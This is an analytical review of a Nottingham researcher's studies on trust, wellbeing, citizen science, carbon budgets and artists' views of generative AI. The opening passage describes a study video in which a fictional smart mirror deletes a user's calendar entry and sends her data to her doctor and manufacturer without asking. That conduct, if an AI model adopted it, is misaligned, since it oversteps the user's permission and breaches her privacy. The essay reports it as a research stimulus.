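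Participants watched two videos about Jenny, a fictional user. In the first, the mirror greets her, praises her posture, suggests a walk and asks before sharing her data. The second covers much the same day, but the mirror nags her about her pills, criticises her posture, deletes a coffee date from her calendar and sends everything to her doctor and the manufacturer. Researchers use such pairs to draw out a wider range of reactions than one story would. These videos probably also suggested some of the objections that participants raised, and everyone saw the unpleasant version last.

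Many participants liked the idea of a system that could pick up changes in their walking or posture between appointments. They wanted it to combine data from their other devices and their NHS records, and to let them enter how tired they felt, since they doubted that a machine could detect fatigue. One compared a stroke survivor's energy to a battery that starts the day less than full. A fixed daily target would discourage such a person, so they wanted to be able to change it themselves.

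People with MS and stroke survivors differed over how technology affected their independence. It gave independence to one man with MS, who used a wheelchair and could use only one arm. He relied on smart-home controls when his wife, who was also his carer, went out. Stroke survivors who were relearning everyday tasks worried that too much help would stop them practising. People with MS were also more relaxed about sharing data with the NHS, especially if their own consultant would use it.

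Some stroke survivors feared that the mirror might record them on a good day and report it to their doctor, and that they would lose their benefits as a result. Making the mirror more accurate would not remove that fear, because it concerns what the authorities would do with a correct reading. Others objected that the mirror couldn't monitor them in another room, that they had no space to exercise in front of it, and that their phone or smart speaker already did most of what it offered.

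The team recommended that users set their own goals and control who sees their data, and that the mirror speak kindly. It should also accept speech, touch and typing, because a stroke can impair the voice or the hands.

Jäger, Dowthwaite and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on RRI in "TAS for Health at Home"* that the project's specialists, who ranged from architects to mental health researchers, took much longer than expected to agree on terms, methods and what counted as valid data. The project leads eventually approached each specialist separately and drew up a list of priorities. The team also used Moral-IT cards, a deck of 52 prompts about privacy, ethics, law and security. They found every card relevant, which was itself a problem, so each member wrote a response to each one.

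The researchers had planned to set up their own patient advisory groups but could not recruit enough people for regular online meetings, so they went to existing MS and stroke groups instead. The MS group suggested looking at how people walk, talk and hold themselves, and the researchers added posture to the videos. Most focus group participants came from the same organisations as the advisers, so their interest in posture is not really independent support for the idea.

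Jäger and colleagues also ask what the mirror should do if it detects a possible skin disease on a visitor. The focus groups did not settle this question. The visitor has not agreed to an examination, and the mirror may be wrong.

Nobody in the study lived with the mirror, so participants could not know whether they would stop noticing its reminders after a month, or whether a doctor would ever look at the data. Their answers about what they had experienced, such as fatigue or missing a step target, deserve more weight than their guesses about using the device. The online format also excluded people with profound aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. The researchers said their next step was to install a real mirror.

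### Carbon budgets, robots and policing

A later project did give people something to use, an app based on a hypothetical policy. Personal carbon allowances, a British policy idea from the 1990s, would give everyone an equal, tradeable right to emit carbon dioxide. They were never adopted, partly because they had little public support. In *Like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic*, Reyes-Cruz, Craigon and colleagues (2024), including Dowthwaite and Fischer, adapted the idea, without the trading, into a Citizen Carbon Budget app. They built the app to provoke discussion and did not argue for its adoption.

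Every user received the same monthly carbon budget of 1,083 kg, based on average UK emissions per person. They entered what they ate from a list of carbon-intensive foods, their gas and electricity readings, and how far and by what transport they travelled. The app estimated the emissions from each entry and subtracted them from the budget. A leaderboard put the lowest emitters at the top. In March 2023 the researchers discussed the idea with four people from three organisations in industry, charity and policymaking. Twelve members of the public then tried the app for a month.

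Taking part made participants more aware of their emissions and led them to reflect on how they lived. The main ethical objection was that everyone had the same budget of 1,083 kg. Someone in a draughty house with no bus service nearby would use it up much faster than someone in a new city flat, without being any more wasteful. An equal allowance is simple to explain and hard to manipulate, but a fairer one would require collecting more personal data about people's homes, health and work.

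The trial provides better evidence than a video does about whether people can put up with entering their meals and meter readings. It provides less evidence about how they would behave under a national scheme, because the 12 participants had volunteered and did not have to answer to the state if they went over budget.

In a companion paper on values in *Technology for Environmental Policy*, Dowthwaite, Reyes-Cruz and colleagues (2024) found that people with stronger social values were more willing to cut their emissions, use the app and accept automated features. They were also more willing to trust the app and the organisations involved. The researchers found no such relationship for personal values, and suggest that different people may need different solutions.

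The contact-tracing survey does not show the same split. Among people who had the NHS app, trust correlated equally (0.47) with wanting to protect oneself and with wanting to protect friends and family. Values and motives are different things, but a likely reason is that the NHS app gave its users some personal protection, whereas reducing one's own carbon footprint does almost nothing to protect oneself from climate change. An appeal to the common good may work for a carbon app mainly with people who already care about the common good.

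Dowthwaite and her co-authors presented this work in September 2024 at the TAS symposium in Austin, Texas, which she co-chaired. She also contributed to two other papers there. In *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes*, Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues (2024) classify the possible outcomes of household robot failures and consider how they affect a robot's trustworthiness. Sorting failures by outcome makes sense because the same fault may cause a robot to drop a cup or leave the front door open, and a householder would judge the two differently.

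Helena Webb was first author of the other paper, *Responsible AI in policing*, and McAuley was a co-author. According to the abstract in the University of Nottingham's repository, people often welcome AI in policing as a way to deal with crime more efficiently, but it brings risks of biased data, inaccuracy and loss of privacy. Members of the public can't delete a police system from their phones, so the number of users wouldn't measure their trust in it.

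## Wellbeing, volunteers' values and artists' views of AI

Most of the trust studies asked people what they thought of a technology. Finding out whether it leaves them better or worse off requires measuring their wellbeing. In *Measuring Online Wellbeing*, Ong, Dowthwaite and colleagues (2021) looked for a questionnaire designed to measure wellbeing in life online and did not find one.

### Measuring wellbeing

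The paper is a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without grading each study. Zhen Xin Ong, of Nottingham's medical school, collected and analysed the data and wrote the first draft. Perez Vallejos supervised, and Dowthwaite edited every draft. The team searched three medical and psychological databases for English-language articles from 2015 to 2019 and found 240. They dropped 160 after reading the abstracts and 17 after reading the full text. The remaining 63 articles used 56 scales, 38 of which measured subjective wellbeing.

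Subjective wellbeing is a person's own judgement of how their life is going. The review divides it into pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and satisfaction with life overall. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings need separate questions because people can have both at once. A new parent, for example, can be joyful and anxious on the same day. Only two of the 38 scales measured all three parts.

One of the 63 studies concerned the internet, and it used the general-purpose Warwick–Edinburgh scale unchanged. That scale asks whether people have been feeling close to others, and someone who spends every evening talking to friends in an online game may not know how to answer. Adding "on social media" to a statement might change how people understand it, so researchers would have to test the scale again. Ong and colleagues recommend a new scale of 3 to 20 questions, mostly with five-point answers,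 that covers at least pleasant and unpleasant feelings over the past week or two. They based this on what existing scales have in common, so it reflects what researchers are used to, which may not work best online.

The gap is probably real, but the search made it look larger than it is. The team looked only for articles with "wellbeing" and a word such as "scale", "measure" or "survey" in the title, so they would have missed a paper titled "Does Facebook make people unhappy?" They also left out research on children, even though they cite the UK's children's code as an example of a law whose effects such a scale could help assess.

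*Assessing relative contribution of Environmental, Behavioural and Social factors on Life Satisfaction* (2023), by Milligan, Harvey and colleagues, compared many possible influences at once. Dowthwaite was the third of six authors. In late 2022, the researchers surveyed 2,849 Londoners who used Olio, an app for giving away spare food. Participants rated their life satisfaction and answered questions about work, money, health and friends. The researchers added official statistics on each person's neighbourhood and, for those who agreed, records of their app use, for a total of 69 variables.

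They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to pick out people who rated their lives below 7 out of 10. Full-time employment contributed most to its predictions. Having family, friends or a community or faith group to rely on also contributed, as did local crime and how closely a person was connected to other Olio users.

The program classified 68% of a separate test group correctly, which the researchers compare with 50% for a dummy model. That comparison may be too generous to the program, because they describe balancing the two groups in the training data but not in the test data. About two thirds of the original sample had scored 7 or more, so if the test group had the same mix, a program that classified everyone as satisfied would have been right about 67% of the time.

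Milligan and colleagues also warn that many of their variables overlap and that the survey took place early in the cost-of-living crisis, which may have made money and work look more important than usual. A prediction also does not identify a cause. For example, unhappiness can lead to job loss as well as result from it.

### Volunteers in science

Dowthwaite has also studied citizen science on Zooniverse, an online platform with about two million registered accounts. In most of its projects, volunteers classify images. In Galaxy Zoo, for example, they classify pictures of galaxies by shape. Several people classify each image, so a single mistake has little effect on the results.

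In 2019 Dowthwaite published a comparison of this work with webcomics, which she knew from her thesis. It drew on the interviews with 11 comic artists and a questionnaire answered by scientists from six Zooniverse projects. Amateur and professional comic artists post on the same sites in the same way, so an amateur can turn professional without anyone's permission. On Zooniverse, the scientists choose the question, release the data and write up the results.

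A few volunteers contribute more than most. One scientist made a volunteer a co-author for checking redshifts, which astronomers use to work out how far away galaxies are. On Gravity Spy, a project that sorts the glitches in gravitational-wave detectors, a volunteer drew a flowchart of every type of glitch.

Based on this comparison, the paper recommends that projects credit volunteers individually, let them help form the questions and conclusions, and have more real conversations on social media. It also defends some of the barriers, because scientific control and peer review give other researchers a reason to trust the results. The comic artists had cared more about credit than about copying, but volunteers may not want credit as much. Only scientists answered the questionnaire, and the paper notes that volunteers generally seem content to have played a small part.

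Dowthwaite later worked with researchers in the United States to survey the volunteers themselves. In *Assessing the Value Orientations of Contributors to Virtual Citizen Science Projects*, Jeong, Jackson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 5,436 volunteers and found that achievement, self-direction and security were their most prominent values. In *How Personal Value Orientations Influence Behaviors in Digital Citizen Science*, Jeong, Jackson and colleagues (2024) examined whether such values predict what volunteers do. They matched the survey answers of 2,605 people to Zooniverse's logs, so they didn't have to rely on volunteers' memories of how much they had contributed.

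The survey used the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, such as someone who likes to think up new ideas and do things their own way, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person. The answers give scores for ten values, which fall into four groups:

- openness to change, such as independence and excitement
- self-enhancement, meaning achievement and power
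- conservation, meaning security, conformity and tradition
- self-transcendence, or concern for the welfare of other people and nature

Correlations between volunteers' scores on the four groups of values and their behaviour ranged from −0.08 to 0.07, which the researchers call negligible. Some small effects appeared in more detailed models. Volunteers who scored one point higher on self-transcendence took part in about two fewer projects, compared with an average of 16. Those who scored higher on self-enhancement worked in slightly more scientific fields, and those who scored higher on openness to change classified more images. None of the four groups of values predicted how many comments a volunteer posted.

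The questionnaire may partly explain the weak correlations. Items meant to measure the same value should draw similar answers, and researchers usually look for a consistency score (Cronbach's alpha) of at least 0.7. The four groups of values scored between 0.41 and 0.50, and the ten separate values between 0.06 and 0.39. Measurement this noisy tends to hide real relationships, so values may matter more than the correlations suggest. Self-transcendence also ranked lowest of the four groups, which is odd for people who volunteer to help scientists. The values in that group rank near the top in most countries.

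The respondents were also unusually committed. Half had made more than 900 classifications, whereas most people who try citizen science contribute once and leave. The study therefore offers little evidence about why people leave. It is still a useful check on the carbon budget research, in which people with stronger social values said they were more willing to cut their emissions, because the Zooniverse logs record what volunteers actually did.

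### Stories about AI

Dowthwaite leads ART-I, or *ARTificial Intelligence: Show Me a Story About AI*, which is also about values. According to the project's website, mainstream media narratives about AI tend to the extreme, "whether dystopian or utopian". The University of Southampton's page about the project, *ARTificial Intelligence*, uses the phrase "doomerism or utopianism". This is a view about media coverage, not about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so people who disagree about that risk could all accept it.

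The utopian half of the complaint has some support. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) looked at online articles that turn up in popular search engines, and gives accessibility for all and effortless creativity as examples of how the technology is presented to artists.

ART-I studies the stories that academic and creative communities tell about AI, particularly in visual art, and the values behind them. Its third research question is how understanding those values can create opportunities for new kinds of art. It uses value-sensitive design, which identifies what the people affected by a technology care about and builds this into the technology's design. ART-I uses those values to make artworks for the public.

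The money comes from RAi UK's Cornerstone programme, which its postdoctoral researchers lead. The team includes Pepita Barnard at Nottingham, Eike Schneiders and Sarah Kiden at Southampton, and others at King's College London, the Open University and Warwick. Schneiders, a lecturer in computer science, studies how people interact with robots and generative AI. Kiden, a research fellow, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025, in an inquiry on regulating AI.

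The researchers ran surveys and workshops, including a full-day workshop on how AI affects artists. According to RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), they collected 36 responses from artists and creatives and identified four tensions in how the sector sees AI. The examples of these tensions below come mainly from a separate survey, reported in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026).

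**Empowerment or disempowerment.** An illustrator who hands a tedious job to a program, and can take it back, gains some control. One respondent in marketing had a boss who said employees needed to embrace AI if they wanted a future at the company. That instruction remained in place even though departments that had tried AI reported that it did some things much worse.

Artists can use AI as a tool to carry out their own ideas or as a partner that contributes ideas. A clothing designer used Photoshop's AI features as a tool to crop and extend images, already knowing what the picture should look like. A 3D artist avoided image generators but still had to work from AI images that clients sent, and so got AI-generated ideas without asking for them.

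Image generators let people who can't draw make things like a cover for a self-published novel. If these tools also take over paid commissions, some of the artists with the fewest other options will lose their income. Jiang and colleagues point out that art is often done outside ordinary salaried jobs, which may make it a more accessible career for disabled people and those who face discrimination at work. A quarter of their respondents were disabled.

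Another 3D artist used AI to transcribe meetings, which did not affect the art itself. A costume designer was planning a PhD in a different field because employers were replacing the designer's work with ChatGPT. The same program can augment artists' work or replace it, because a studio whose artists work twice as fast can take on more projects or employ fewer artists.

### Drawing the line

The team raised these tensions with artists in ART-I's *Open Call for Artists* (2025), which asked, "Where do you draw the line?" It offered up to three UK-based artists awards of £2,500 each for about seven days' work. Applicants had to reflect on authorship, ownership and responsibility, and say whether they would use AI. They could work in any visual medium and would keep the rights to their work. Each winner also had to supply a short video showing how they had made the work, including any use of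 AI, so visitors could see the decisions behind it.

Beth Tianxin Xia, a master's student in Edinburgh, was one of the three artists chosen. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Student Spotlight* (2026) describes Xia's *Seven Pigeons*, a series of seven black-and-white digital pictures. Xia set up a custom version of ChatGPT and told it to write about how an "abstract entity" between two objects would perceive a pigeon, then drew what the text suggested. Visitors could read the texts as printed letters or hear them through interactive sound devices.

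People usually write the prompt and the machine makes the picture. Xia reversed these roles, and said the aim was to explore "the machine nature of AI". ChatGPT is hard to classify as "tool or partner" in this work, because it supplied the ideas but Xia designed the odd task that produced them.

RAi UK's annual report gave autumn 2025 as the planned date for the exhibition, while the open call listed a preview in November and a public opening in January. According to the University of Nottingham's *'Show Me a Story About AI' Exhibition and Launch Party*, the exhibition ran at City Arts in Nottingham from 28 January to 25 February 2026, and Nottingham Central Library showed exhibits from 16 February to 15 April. Xia and other artists took part in a panel discussion around the launch.

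ART-I's second aim was to get the public to reflect on AI in more varied ways. To tell whether it succeeded, the team would need to know what visitors thought before and after, or at least what they said on the way out, since attendance alone would not show this. Neither Nottingham's nor Edinburgh's account covers what visitors thought or said.

### What 36 responses can support

RAi UK argues that artists' perspectives are essential evidence in debates about responsible AI, and that assessing AI's cultural effects should be integral to governing it. The best reason to agree is that artists notice harms that other evidence misses. One artist in the survey by Jiang and colleagues had seen people falsely accused of using AI and now recorded the making of most pieces as proof. Neither tests of image quality nor statistics on artists' earnings would reveal that burden.

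Thirty-six responses can be enough to find problems of this kind. A random sample of that size would have about a 98% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up a tenth of all artists. But it would give only a rough estimate of how common a view is. If half of the 36 held a view, the true share could easily be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The real uncertainty is greater, because people who answer a survey or spend a day at a workshop about AI are not a random sample.

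Jiang and colleagues had more than ten times as many respondents, 378 professional visual artists, and got much more one-sided results. They recruited between October 2025 and January 2026, and asked artists who came through online communities to prove they were professionals, for example with a portfolio.

| Professional visual artists in the 2026 survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Dislike generative AI | 99% |
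| Strongly dislike it | 92% |
| Never use it in their work | 85% |
| Believe they compete with it | 80% |
| Believe it has reduced their opportunities to earn | 90% |
| Believe it has reduced their income | 54% |

These figures may not represent artists in general either. The first author, who is also an illustrator, recruited largely through fellow artists and social media, and presented the survey as a study of effects on the workplace. The researchers accept that this may have attracted people with strong, negative views. A larger sample would reduce random error but wouldn't correct for who chooses to take part. Only 14 respondents said they lived in the UK.

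Still, the contrast shows that ART-I's summary leaves out how many artists held each view. The pair "empowerment vs. disempowerment" would read the same if 35 of the 36 had felt disempowered, so a policymaker could not infer from the four tensions that artists are evenly divided.

The tensions also largely leave out artists who refuse to use AI. Whether AI is a tool or a partner matters much less to an artist who wants neither, and Jiang and colleagues argue that researchers should ask whether workers want AI to augment them at all. ART-I's open call did allow for refusal, describing the project as examining how artists integrate AI "(or not)".

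ART-I's responses are therefore most useful early in policymaking, when officials are deciding what to ask. RAi UK has responded to the government's consultation on copyright and AI, for instance. Artists' accounts could show officials that they need to ask about false accusations and pressure from employers as well as payment for training data. To find out how many artists would accept a particular licensing scheme, the government would need a much larger survey that also reached artists who don't want to talk about AI.
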